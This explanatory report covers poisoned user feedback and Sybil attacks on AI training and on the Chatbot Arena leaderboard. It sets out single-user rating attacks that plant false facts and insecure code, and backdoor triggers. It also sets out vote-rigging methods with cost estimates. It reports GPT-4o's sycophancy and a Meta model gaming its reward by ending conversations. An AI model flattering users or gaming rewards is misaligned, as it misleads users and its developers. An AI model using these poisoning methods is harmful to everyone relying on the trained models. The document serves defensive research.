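# Sybil resistance and reputation weighting for user feedback that trains AI models

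## How user feedback reaches a model and where fake accounts enter

User feedback means signals from ordinary users about a model's answers. It is explicit when a user rates or votes, and inferred when the developer judges approval or annoyance from what the user did next. Many chatbots put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and some let users attach an emoji. Conversation logs show whether a person carried on, complained or left. Developers train later versions of the model on this feedback.

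The company sees accounts, though, not the people behind them. One party can open many accounts and present them as separate people. Each of these accounts is a Sybil, and using many of them to gain influence in a system is a Sybil attack. A party that uses its accounts to push a model towards some behaviour is giving poisoned feedback. The effect of that feedback depends on how ratings are handled after they are submitted.

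### From a rating to a new model

Developers first train a model on a large body of text and then shape its behaviour in a second stage, post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company carries out that stage. OpenAI first fine-tunes the model on good answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect how the final model behaves.

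A thumbs-up applies only to the answer its user saw, but reinforcement learning needs scores for answers nobody has seen yet. Developers therefore use feedback to train a reward model, which scores answers to guide the training of another model. For comparisons between two answers, they usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which treats the probability that a person prefers one answer as a function of the difference between the two scores. If users instead react to single answers with thumbs or emojis, the reward model estimates the probability that an answer will receive a given reaction.

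Preference tuning is any training that makes a model more likely to give answers people rated well and less likely to give those they rated badly. Some methods do this without a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) explains step by step, trains the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A related method, KTO, needs only likes and dislikes of single answers. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues used both methods in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025).

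Feedback usually goes through some filtering between collection and training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's pipeline for chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The pipeline removes conversations that fail privacy and safety checks, prunes prompts that closely resemble one another, and then adjusts the mix, for instance by limiting each character to 3% of the conversations. The pruning would also weaken a crude attack that repeats one prompt from many accounts. But the listed constraints limit conversations per character, not per user, and one party can talk to many characters.

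Finally, the developer tries the new model on a fraction of users and, if the results are good, releases it to everyone. The feedback is worth attacking because, after this release, a rating from one account can change the answers that other users receive.

### Meta's Love reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, followed one signal from Meta's general chatbot, Meta AI, to a retrained model. Users can press and hold on an answer to leave a heart, the Love reaction, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers chose it over thumbs because it was unambiguous and, of the signals they compared, had the strongest positive correlation with users still being active in their second week.

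The training set held 1 million conversations, 100,000 of which carried a Love reaction. A random sample of 1 million messages would have held about 1,000 such reactions, so an answer with a Love reaction was roughly a hundred times as likely to enter the set as one without. Oversampling is a reasonable way to train a classifier on a rare event, but it also makes each Love reaction more valuable to an attacker. If 1,000 fake reactions all entered the set, they would make up 1% of the positive examples.

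The resulting reward model, P[Love], estimates the probability that an answer will receive a Love reaction. Across ten earlier chatbot versions, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in real Love reactions. Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a larger model, varying only the weight on P[Love] and keeping the weights on helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

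| Weight on P[Love] | Love reactions against baseline | Answers containing "bye" | Helpfulness score | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

The "bye" column shows reward hacking, in which a model raises its score through a surface feature that happens to accompany good ratings. People often leave a heart as they close a conversation, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one. That twofold difference was enough to make the word almost four times as common in the model's output. Under the heaviest weight, the model began to end conversations for no reason, sometimes saying goodbye turn after turn. Nobody planted the link between "bye" and hearts, but an attacker would try to create such a link on purpose.

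P[Love] tended to score valid refusals too low, since users seldom give a heart to a refusal, and a light safety filter barely helped. The researchers therefore chose to "not apply major filtering" and to "retain adversarial examples", leaving the separate safety reward to correct the bias. That reward defends against harmful answers but would do little against a campaign to promote a product or a political line in polite language. The researchers also mention no limit on reactions per account when they describe the training set. P[Love] was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and mostly registered tone, which may have given some protection by making it harder to use fake reactions to plant a single fact.

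### When honest users mislead training

OpenAI's best-known failure with user feedback involved no attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began a full rollback on 28 April, which took about 24 hours. Its early assessment was that the changes in the update had together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been holding this sycophancy in check. Because the update also changed other things, including how memory was handled, the effect of the thumbs data cannot be isolated from this episode.

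Some expert testers felt that the updated model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because it did well in offline tests and in an A/B test, a trial in which a small group of users receives the new model. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so a similar signal helped both to train the model and to clear it for release. Fake accounts active during such a trial would distort the test results as well as the training.

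Meta's character team came to distrust user signals after working through 15 versions of its model. Nie and colleagues call reward models built on them "unsuitable for direct optimization in online RL", that is, in reinforcement learning on answers the model writes as it trains. They give four reasons:

- Users skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the reward model favours long answers over useful questions.
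- Thumbs cluster at the end of conversations, among thanks and good-nights, which rewards flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs so much between, say, romantic role-play and image generation that the reward model can score the topic and ignore the answer.
- The mood of earlier turns leaks into the score of the latest one.

Their twelfth version showed the wider danger of trusting a reward model too much. On user traffic, its answers scored higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, yet engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The warning sign was the gap between that win rate and the 43.7% measured on internal traffic, which outside accounts could not affect.

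Meta's team now takes its main reward from the preferences of trained annotators. It uses user signals only as an extra score in rejection sampling, where the model writes several answers to a prompt and the best-scoring one becomes a training example. Fake thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings could still change which answer is chosen, but the attacker would not control the main score. This is probably the strongest protection in the three cases, though Meta adopted it for reasons unrelated to fraud.

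Inferred feedback has the same problem. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined follow-up messages in a public collection of chatbot conversations and found that about 82% expressed no view of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Even the few positive messages are an unreliable signal. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that users tend to praise a model for complying with requests it should have refused. Plenty of honest feedback therefore looks much like hostile feedback, and a filter that removes everything odd will also remove feedback from real users.

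Peng and colleagues also measured how much a few labels can affect a reward model. Their training set held about 186,000 items, and in 572 of them a user, acting independently, had complained about a refusal that was correct. When those labels were left uncorrected, their smaller reward model picked the right answer in 28.5% of tests where refusing was right. Correcting them changed only 0.3% of the data but raised this to 90.4%, while accuracy on harmless requests that deserved an answer fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

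### Why one party can pose as many

The term Sybil attack comes from work on peer-to-peer networks, in which computers owned by strangers store and process data for one another. These networks keep copies of a file on several machines so that one hostile machine cannot destroy it. This protection fails if those machines are really one machine using several names. Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can in general pose as many. The exceptions require everyone to have nearly equal resources and all checks to happen at once across the system, conditions he considered unrealistic at scale.

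His argument starts from the only direct way two strangers can prove they are separate, which is to do something that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard computational puzzles within a time limit. A party with fifty times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can solve fifty puzzles and pass as fifty participants. If the checks do not all happen at the same time, an attacker can create any number of identities by using the same computer to solve one puzzle after another.

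Letting existing members vouch for newcomers does not help much. If a system admits anyone vouched for by ten members, an attacker who gets ten identities accepted can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others. If members run their checks at different times, even an attacker with minimal resources can present a different identity to each group of ten honest members, and so obtain 100 identities in a system with 1,000 of them.

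A chatbot company is a kind of central authority, so Douceur's result does not mean it must fail. But its list of accounts does not show who is behind each one, so the company has to rely on a third party, such as an email provider, a phone network or a card issuer. Douceur warned about this kind of dependence. Some networks of his day identified machines by their internet addresses and so implicitly depended on the body that allocates addresses. An unrelated change by that body could undo their security. His point about timing also applies. People sign up over months and years, so an attacker can often reuse whatever a sign-up check demands. Such checks mostly set an identity cost, which is what an attacker pays to obtain one more accepted account.

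### The weighted loss

Training on user feedback, whether of a reward model or of the chatbot itself, amounts to solving one minimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{u} w_u \sum_{i \in D_u} \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here θ is the set of numbers in the model that training adjusts, u is a user, and D_u is the set of feedback items from that user. The loss ℓ_i(θ) measures how badly the model fits item i. For P[Love], the loss is large when the model gave a low probability to a heart that a user left. The influence weight w_u multiplies the loss on every item from user u. By default every w_u is 1, so an account with 500 ratings counts 500 times as much in the sum as an account with one.

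The company can only sum over accounts, so each Sybil adds its own term. An attacker's total weight is the number of accounts, times the items each gets into the training set, times the weight of each account. The defender can make accounts harder or more expensive to obtain, limit the items per account (for instance with a per-user cap), lower w_u for accounts that have not earned trust or raise it for those that have, and find and remove suspect accounts, which sets their w_u to zero. These measures depend on one another. A strict limit per account achieves little if the attacker can easily create more accounts, and making accounts harder to obtain won't stop an attacker who can submit everything the attack needs from one account.

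### Shares and fixed numbers

The weight an attacker needs depends on the goal. Someone who wants to change a model's general preferences has to outweigh the honest users who rate the same kind of answer every day. Researchers usually measure such attacks as a share of the data. *TPO* (2026), a paper on training methods that tolerate bad data, reversed the preferred and rejected answers in 10% to 40% of the training pairs and measured the remaining average accuracy.

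Honest data does less to counteract an attack with a narrow goal, because few honest items are relevant to that goal. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a few planted documents, meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest and the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share in fine-tuning, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 items to 100,000.

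These attackers wrote the training text themselves, which a user with a thumbs-up button cannot do. Souly and colleagues also did not show that the planted behaviour survives realistic post-training. The closest evidence for ratings comes from Hillel and colleagues, who found that hundreds of feedback items from one ordinary user can be enough.

An example with invented but plausible figures shows how the difference affects an attacker's budget. Suppose honest users supply 1 million items, all weights are equal and each account may contribute ten items. An attacker who needs 10% of the total must add about 111,000 items from about 11,100 accounts, while one who needs 250 items must have 25 accounts. Adding a dollar to the price of an account costs the first attacker about $11,100 and the second $25. If the honest user base doubles, the first attacker needs twice as many accounts, while the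 second still needs 25.

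## One user's ratings: the MIT feedback-poisoning experiment

Early research on poisoned preference data gave little reason to worry about a single user. In 2023 Rando and Tramèr poisoned a reward model's training data to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a chosen trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that a backdoor that worked on any prompt needed about 5% of that data. Later attacks typically let the attacker control both the prompt and the answer, whereas a chatbot user writes prompts and rates answers but cannot write the answers. Many researchers also believed that preference tuning changed a model's tone and style but not its knowledge.

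Hillel and colleagues at MIT tested whether someone with only a user's access could plant a false fact, a false news story or an insecure coding habit in a model.

### Rewarding an answer the model already gives

A user can only reward answers that the model writes, so the attacker needs prompts to which the model sometimes gives the false answer. If the model always gave that answer, rewarding it would change almost nothing. Hillel and colleagues used prompts that led the model to give an honest answer about half the time and the false one the other half. The attacker rates the false answers up and the honest ones down.

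A simplified case with only two possible answers shows why even odds suit the attacker. Let p be the probability that the model gives the false answer. An upvote on that answer shifts the model's leaning between the two (technically, the log-odds) by an amount proportional to 1 − p. A downvote on the honest answer shifts it the same way by an amount proportional to p. The attacker gets to cast the upvote in a fraction p of attempts and the downvote in the rest, so the average shift per prompt is proportional to

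$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

The average shift is largest, at 0.5, when p is one half. If the model gives the false answer only 1% of the time, the shift is about 0.02, and the attacker needs roughly 25 times as many prompts for the same effect.

Capable models are no harder to bring into this state. In the researchers' tests, GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer 43% of the time and Qwen 2.5-7B gave it 47% of the time. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, included it in 68% of its replies, often with other text.

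All this trains the model's response to an odd prompt that nobody else will type. The attack works only if the training also changes answers to ordinary questions, which it can do because the same weights produce both. To encourage this, the researchers also tried prompts that contained the ordinary question whose answer they wanted to change.

### What 200 poisoned ratings did

Hillel and colleagues ran their main experiments on Zephyr-7B and checked them on Qwen 2.5-7B. The standard training set had 2,000 items, of which 200 were poisoned. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers scored by AI, and stood in for honest users' feedback. The researchers assembled the attacker's ratings with a program rather than collecting them from a live chatbot. They trained mostly with KTO, which learns from likes and dislikes, and repeated one experiment with DPO, which learns from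 pairs of answers.

The researchers measured success with two tests. In the multiple-choice test, the model chose between a true and a false statement. In the open-ended test, it answered a question in its own words, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer reflected the planted content.

| Planted behaviour | Method | Multiple choice | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | KTO | 5% before, 51% or 65% after | No carry-over with up to 2,000 poisoned items |
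| False financial news | KTO | 34% before, 80.7% after | No carry-over with up to 2,000 poisoned items |
| Insecure code | KTO | 53% after | 60% after |
| Invented animal | DPO | 11% | 5% |

For the invented animal, the higher figure of 65% came from prompts that included the ordinary question. An attacker who could write the training items directly would have done much better. When the researchers paired the question with the false answer themselves, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. In all these experiments, the model's score on a short general-knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only standard benchmarks would not have noticed the poisoning.

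With only two options, a model that guessed would pick the false one half the time. The rise from 5% to 51% therefore means the model stopped recognising the animal as invented, and only the 65% result shows it leaning towards the attacker's claim. The financial stories, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500, started from a higher base because small models are often unsure about such questions. Hillel and colleagues think this makes their result conservative. It seems at least as likely that the result overstates the effect, since the attack depends on the model being unsure.

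### Choosing a false answer and writing one

The open-ended results are closer to what users would see. The planted habit of writing insecure code carried over well to these answers. The model learned to switch off the check that a program is talking to the genuine server, which leaves the program working but lets an eavesdropper read or alter the traffic. With the standard 200 poisoned items, the model wrote this flaw into 60% of its solutions.

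The invented animal and the false news did not carry over into the model's answers when the researchers used training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 items and poisoned 10% to 40% of them. The model kept reverting to its earlier knowledge. In a preliminary run with 10,000 items, 5,000 of them poisoned, planted content appeared in only 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues expect the attack to succeed with more data, but no single user of a popular chatbot could supply half of its training feedback.

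Their explanation is that making an existing habit more common is easier than replacing what a model knows with something new. A coding model might already write insecure shortcuts, but it would not already write about the invented animal. The training settings may also have played a part. For the open-ended tests, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to a fifth of its usual value and went through the data three times, because stronger training made the model break down.

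The DPO results were weak on both tests. Hillel and colleagues call them comparable to the KTO results, but 11% is far below 51% or 65%. The experiment shows that the attack is not confined to one training method, but it gives little reason to fear a small attack of this kind on DPO training.

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, found a similar gap with a stronger attacker, who wrote the answers as well as choosing between them. They poisoned 10% of the pairs in a public preference dataset to make models speak badly of AI whenever the subject came up. After DPO, Pythia-2.8B did so in 30% of new answers and Qwen 2.5-7B in 7%, up from 1% each. When they planted behaviours through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate complete answers, they succeeded in 82% to 100% of cases, though with other models and mostly other behaviours.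 They ran each setting once, so the exact figures could change on a rerun.

The models had nonetheless learned the poisoned preference. Before training, Pythia gave the negative answer the higher probability in 6.5% of the poisoned pairs, and afterwards in 98.7%. For Qwen the figure went from 1.3% to 99.6%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the reason lies in what DPO optimises. For each pair it minimises

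$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\big)$$

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, r(y) is the logarithm of how many times likelier an answer has become since training began, σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and β sets how sharply the gap counts. Only the difference between the two answers matters. Suppose the poisoned answer starts at one in a million and the honest one at one in a thousand. Training can satisfy the formula by pushing the honest answer down to one in a million as well. The poisoned answer has then gained a thousandfold on its rival without becoming any more common.

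This probably helps explain the MIT results too. In a multiple-choice test, the model sees the false statement and compares it with the other options, which is close to what preference data teaches. In an open-ended answer, the false claim competes with everything else the model could write. It is therefore easier for an attacker to make a model favour one of two familiar products than to make it state, unprompted, a fact it hasn't seen before.

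### Why more honest data may not help

The result most relevant to fake accounts came when the researchers varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data in the false-news experiment. The effect was already statistically significant with 100 poisoned items. Even when they mixed those items with 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false story in 73% of trials. One person could submit 100 ratings from one account in an afternoon, but would need ten accounts if the developer accepted only ten from each.

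Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning. They taught GPT-3.5-Turbo to switch into German after a trigger phrase and counted how many poisoned examples it took to succeed more than 80% of the time. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples in total, the answer was between 50 and 90. They also fitted a curve to these runs, in which the success rate with k poisoned examples in a dataset of n is

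$$\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}$$

On this curve, increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate by only about five. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit their data about as well, so the slow growth is more reliable than the exact figure.

A different kind of attack gave a similar result. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes poisoned examples that make a model reproduce its training data nearly word for word. With 100 poisoned examples, the rate of copying in two models stayed between 6.0% and 7.5% as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.

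Hillel and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Every poisoned item pushes the model towards the same answer, while honest ratings of recipes, essays and holiday plans push it in many other directions and so do little to cancel the attack.

Most training also goes through the whole dataset a fixed number of times, so a dataset ten times as large takes ten times as many steps, and the model still trains on every poisoned item. Souly and colleagues found that an attack took more poisoned examples to succeed when each batch (the group of examples a model processes in one step) contained more of them. This suggests that the number of separate steps on poisoned data matters.

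Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies did not vary the mix of clean and poisoned data and often reported only the poisoned share. The older 5% threshold may therefore not apply to larger datasets, where an attack may need a much smaller share.

### When the share still matters

The argument about counts holds only if honest data has little to do with the attacker's target. That was true by design in the MIT experiment, because UltraFeedback was unlikely to contain ratings of statements about an animal the researchers had invented. On a popular subject, a chatbot company would receive many honest ratings of the answers the attacker wants to change, which would counteract the attacker's ratings. The attacker would then have to outnumber the honest users who rate that subject, but not all of the chatbot's users.

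Changing a model's preferences on every subject is harder still. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites a 2025 theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues, which found that misleading a model by adding data may take a large amount of poisoned data.

How the developer samples ratings also matters. If the company draws a fixed number from a growing pool, it selects fewer of the attacker's ratings as the pool grows, so the outcome again depends on the attacker's share of the pool. No experiment described here reached the scale of Meta's set of 1 million conversations with feedback from real users. The MIT group stopped at about 10,000 items, and the 100,000 examples in the largest fine-tuning runs by Souly and colleagues were questions with complete answers, not ratings.

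The number of poisoned examples required also depends on the learning rate. In the German-language experiment with 1,000 examples, Souly and colleagues needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate they tried and 90 at the lowest. A company that uses a low learning rate when training on user feedback therefore gains some protection, but its model also learns more slowly from honest users.

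Later training can also weaken an attack. When Souly and colleagues gave their poisoned GPT-3.5-Turbo 100 examples of German questions answered in English, the attack's success rate fell below 30%. Those examples contradicted the planted behaviour, so a developer would have to know what that behaviour was before choosing them. More general training on clean data may be less effective. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), two passes of DPO on 10,000 clean mathematics examples weakened an attack on a 3-billion-parameter model, but the attack's success rate stayed above 50% and the model became worse at its ordinary tasks.

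Clean data can even make an attack stronger. Clarke and colleagues trained small models on 600 requests for a bird's name, each beginning with "Michael" and answered with a name that had gone out of use since the 1830s. With these examples alone, at most 10% of the models' replies to Michael had a 19th-century character. When the researchers added 20,000 requests from James and Alice, answered with current bird names, the figure rose to 72% in one model and 77% in another. Replies to other people stayed mostly modern.

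Without the clean examples, the model cannot tell whether the old-fashioned answers go with birds or with Michael. The clean examples settle the matter. Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a simple formula for L, the strength with which the planted behaviour appears when the trigger is present:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly training discourages the model from linking the behaviour to the task or to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give an L of 0.03 on their own and 0.76 alongside 100,000 closely matched clean examples. Adding more clean data cannot raise L above 1/(1 + c/n_p), which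 depends only on the number of poisoned examples.

Clarke and colleagues worked with complete training texts, so it is unclear how far their finding applies to ratings. If it does, honest ratings of the same question asked in a normal way would teach the model to associate the false answer with the strange prompts used in the MIT attack. Ordinary users, who never type such prompts, would be safer, but anyone who knew the wording could still bring out the false answer. A company that tested a suspicious batch of feedback by training on it alone might also see no effect and wrongly clear the batch.

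### Defences that look at the data

Hillel and colleagues reported their attack to major AI companies but could not test it against those companies' safeguards. Other researchers have tested ways to limit the damage without knowing who submitted the data.

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) studied an attacker who reverses the preferred and rejected answers in existing pairs. In the simple models they analysed, reversing a pair changes its effect on training by a fixed amount, which is larger when the two answers differ more. The developer can therefore work out in advance which pairs would do the most harm if reversed. The defence drops the K potentially most harmful pairs, or gives them less weight, where K is the largest number of reversals the developer expects.

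The researchers reversed 48,000 of 160,000 pairs and measured how far the resulting model strayed from one trained on clean data. When the attacker reversed the most harmful pairs, dropping them cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. The gain was small when the attacker chose pairs to steer the model towards a particular target: a standard penalty on large changes to the model left a distance of 0.130, and dropping pairs as well reduced it to 0.118. With fewer reversals, the loss of good data could outweigh the benefit of dropping pairs. The method is therefore better suited to a mass attack than to 100 ratings from one person, and the researchers have only begun to test it on more complex models.

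Filters for unusual text have also done poorly. Wu and colleagues scored training examples by how predictable their wording was and set the filter to reject no more than 5% of clean examples. It caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one task and none in two others, because the poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text. They also had language models rewrite the data, which removed rare-word triggers and nearly all invisible-character triggers, but when the trigger was a topic, it survived in over 99% of cases.

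In the MIT attack, the attacker has to put the false claim into the prompt because the model would not make it up unaided. A developer could therefore discard ratings on answers that mostly repeat the user's own words. This filter would also discard honest feedback on translation and editing, and it would miss the insecure code, where the planted part of the answer is only a few characters long.

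For code, the company can check the rated answers themselves. In *Hail to the Thief* (2025), a language model that screened answers before training stopped every attempt to plant text or code, although it failed against an attack meant only to disrupt the model. The experiments used training shared among many computers, but a chatbot company could screen highly rated answers in the same way.

A company can also train a model without ratings when a rule can check whether an answer is right. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that this kind of training contains no outside preferences for an attacker to poison. The method suits mathematics and programming better than advice or conversation. In programming, the rule must also cover security, because a test that only checks whether a program works would pass the insecure code from the MIT experiment.

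## Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena and the cost of each defence

A developer can also look at who submitted a rating. The most detailed public evidence on defences of this kind comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that publishes a ranking of language models based on visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer it anonymously, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names.

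The site, now called Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. In October 2026 investors valued it at $3.1 billion, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Developers test unreleased models there under codenames, and Arena's *FAQ* says users' votes can influence "which models move forward". The company also shares conversation data from these tests with the developers to help them improve their models, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). An older policy, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, promised those developers samples of up to 20% of the votes. A rigged vote could therefore affect which model a company releases, and perhaps how it trains the next one.

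Chatbot Arena scores models using the Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models on comparisons. Two research groups simulated rigging on the site's real vote records without changing the live ranking. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) worked with the site's developers, some of whom were co-authors. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) looked for a more efficient attack.

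### Recognising an anonymous model

To promote one model, an attacker has to recognise its answers. Asking a model for its name often works, but Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model names itself. Huang and colleagues instead collected 50 answers to the same prompt from each of 22 models and trained a simple classifier to identify a model from the words in its answers.

With ordinary English prompts, the classifier distinguished a target model from the others in 92% to 96% of test cases. Prompts about mathematics or code, or in other languages, raised its accuracy above 95% for most models. Even a classifier given only an answer's word count was right about 70% of the time. The company behind the target model could identify its answers more easily, by logging every answer the model gives and looking for a match.

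### Few votes but many prompts

Huang and colleagues ran their simulations on 1.67 million votes from about 477,000 users. Their attacker voted for or against the target model whenever the classifier recognised it and otherwise abstained. Six of the eight possible one-place moves within the top five took fewer than 1,000 votes, and the other two took 1,236 and 3,125. Pushing the third-placed model down took the most votes because that model already had 77,509, about four times as many as the models just above and below it.

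The attacker also has to submit many prompts that lead to no vote. Huang and colleagues count every submitted prompt as an interaction, with or without a vote. Raising the second-placed model to first took 696 votes but 45,000 interactions. The ranking had 129 models and each battle shows two, so a given model appears in about one battle in 64.5. Multiplying 696 votes by 64.5 gives roughly 45,000 interactions.

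A real attacker would probably cast more votes than these figures, which seem to leave out votes cast when the classifier wrongly reports the target. At the simulation's assumed false alarm rate of 5%, 45,000 interactions would produce more than 2,000 false alarms. The target really appeared in fewer than 700 battles, and the published vote counts are close to that number. Mistaken votes would be spread across many models and have little effect on the ranking, but they would give the site more evidence of odd behaviour.

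Models near the bottom are easier to move because they have fewer votes. Raising the last-placed model by four places took 381 votes, while raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. New models are probably vulnerable for the same reason, since Arena can list a model after 1,000 votes, which leaves an attacker fewer honest votes to outweigh. Arena may also show new models more often, so an attacker would encounter the target model sooner.

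A move of one place can also mean very little. Arena publishes a range of possible ranks for each model, and neighbouring models' ranges can overlap. The attack matters most when a single place has commercial value, as first place does.

### Votes in battles without the target

Min and colleagues observed that an attacker who votes only when the target model appears wastes most of the effort, because this means abstaining in more than 98% of battles. Votes between two other models can also change the target's rank, because the Bradley-Terry model fits all the scores together.

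If models a and b have scores r_a and r_b, the model puts the probability that a wins at σ(r_a − r_b), where σ turns any number into a probability. When the scores fit the votes as well as possible, each model's actual number of wins equals the number its score predicts. For a target t, this means

$$W_t = \sum_{j} n_{tj}\,\sigma(r_t - r_j)$$

where W_t is the target's number of wins, counting a tie as half, and n_tj is the number of battles it has had with model j. Suppose the attacker votes for model j in a battle against some other model. The score r_j rises, so the formula now predicts fewer wins for the target against j. The target's actual wins have not changed, and its score must rise to restore the balance. Its past results now count for more because they came against a stronger opponent. The attacker can also vote against the model one place above the target whenever that model appears.

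In the researchers' simulations, the attacker identified both models, worked out the effect of each possible vote and chose the one that helped the target most. Min and colleagues count every battle as a vote, so their vote totals can be compared with Huang and colleagues' interaction counts.

With 20,000 rigged votes, an attacker who acted only when the target model appeared raised it four places on average, while one who used every battle raised it about ten. In a separate demonstration, the researchers raised Phi-3-small, a small Microsoft model, by 15 places, whereas about 27,000 honest votes moved it by only one. Some of the tests started from 92nd place, where moving up takes fewer votes, so the results do not show that an attacker could raise a model ten places near the top.

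The attack raised the target model five or six places even when that model never appeared. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the gain by only about one place. Honest votes between other models do little to cancel rigging aimed at one model, much as unrelated honest ratings did little to protect the model in the MIT experiment.

Min and colleagues also ran a more realistic test with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, in which the attacker had to identify the models from their answers. An attacker with the full vote record gained about five places on average, while one who saw only the public scores gained about three. Publishing the record therefore helps attackers, though it also lets outsiders check the ranking.

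### What each defence adds to the cost

Huang and colleagues put the attacker's expenses into one formula. Suppose an attack needs N actions and the site allows m actions per account. The attacker then needs N/m accounts, rounded up, and pays the identity cost for each. Every action may carry its own cost, and building the classifier is a one-time expense. The total is

$$C = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{setup}}$$

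where the half-brackets mean rounding up. Without defences, one free account can do everything and actions cost almost nothing, so the attacker pays little beyond the set-up cost of at most $440. Arena was never quite this open, as it already had some protection against bots.

Raising the second-placed model to first took 45,000 interactions. If the site allows 50 per account, the attacker needs 900 accounts. At an assumed $1 each, the accounts cost $900, and the classifier brings the total to $1,340. Real account prices vary between services. The table shows how each defence changes this example.

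| Defence | What it changes | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Raises the cost per account | Each extra dollar per account adds $900 |
| Rate limit | Lowers m, so the attack needs more accounts | Cutting m from 50 to 25 doubles the accounts to 1,800 |
| CAPTCHA on every prompt | Raises the cost per action | Each tenth of a cent per CAPTCHA adds $45 |
| Unique prompts | Raises the cost per action | At $2.20 per prompt, adds up to $99,000 |

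Huang and colleagues consider requiring users to log in the most effective way to raise the cost of an account. The site can ask for an email address, a social media profile or a phone number, which most honest users already have. But people may vote differently when they aren't anonymous.

A rate limit has to cover prompts as well as votes. If it only capped votes at 50 per account, an attacker would need just 14 accounts to cast the 696 votes, because they could submit unlimited prompts and abstain on the others. Huang and colleagues suggest basing the limit on the behaviour of honest users, for instance the median, but a limit at the median would restrict many of the site's most active users.

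The formula does not directly show that rate limits reset. If the site allows 50 prompts a day, an attacker who can wait 30 days gets 1,500 prompts from each account and needs 30 accounts instead of 900. A daily limit therefore works best against someone in a hurry, such as a company that wants a high rank in the week of a launch. To stop a patient attacker, the site would need a per-user cap that doesn't reset.

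Under the unique-prompt rule, the site ignores or gives less weight to votes on prompts it has seen before, so the attacker has to train a new classifier for each prompt. Huang and colleagues put the cost of each classifier at $2.20, the price of 50 answers from each of 30 models. The $99,000 in the table, which makes this rule look by far the most expensive for the attacker, assumes a new prompt for every interaction. If the site checks only prompts that lead to a vote, the attacker can reuse a prompt until the target model appears, vote, and then switch to a new one. The attack then takes 696 prompts and costs about $1,530.

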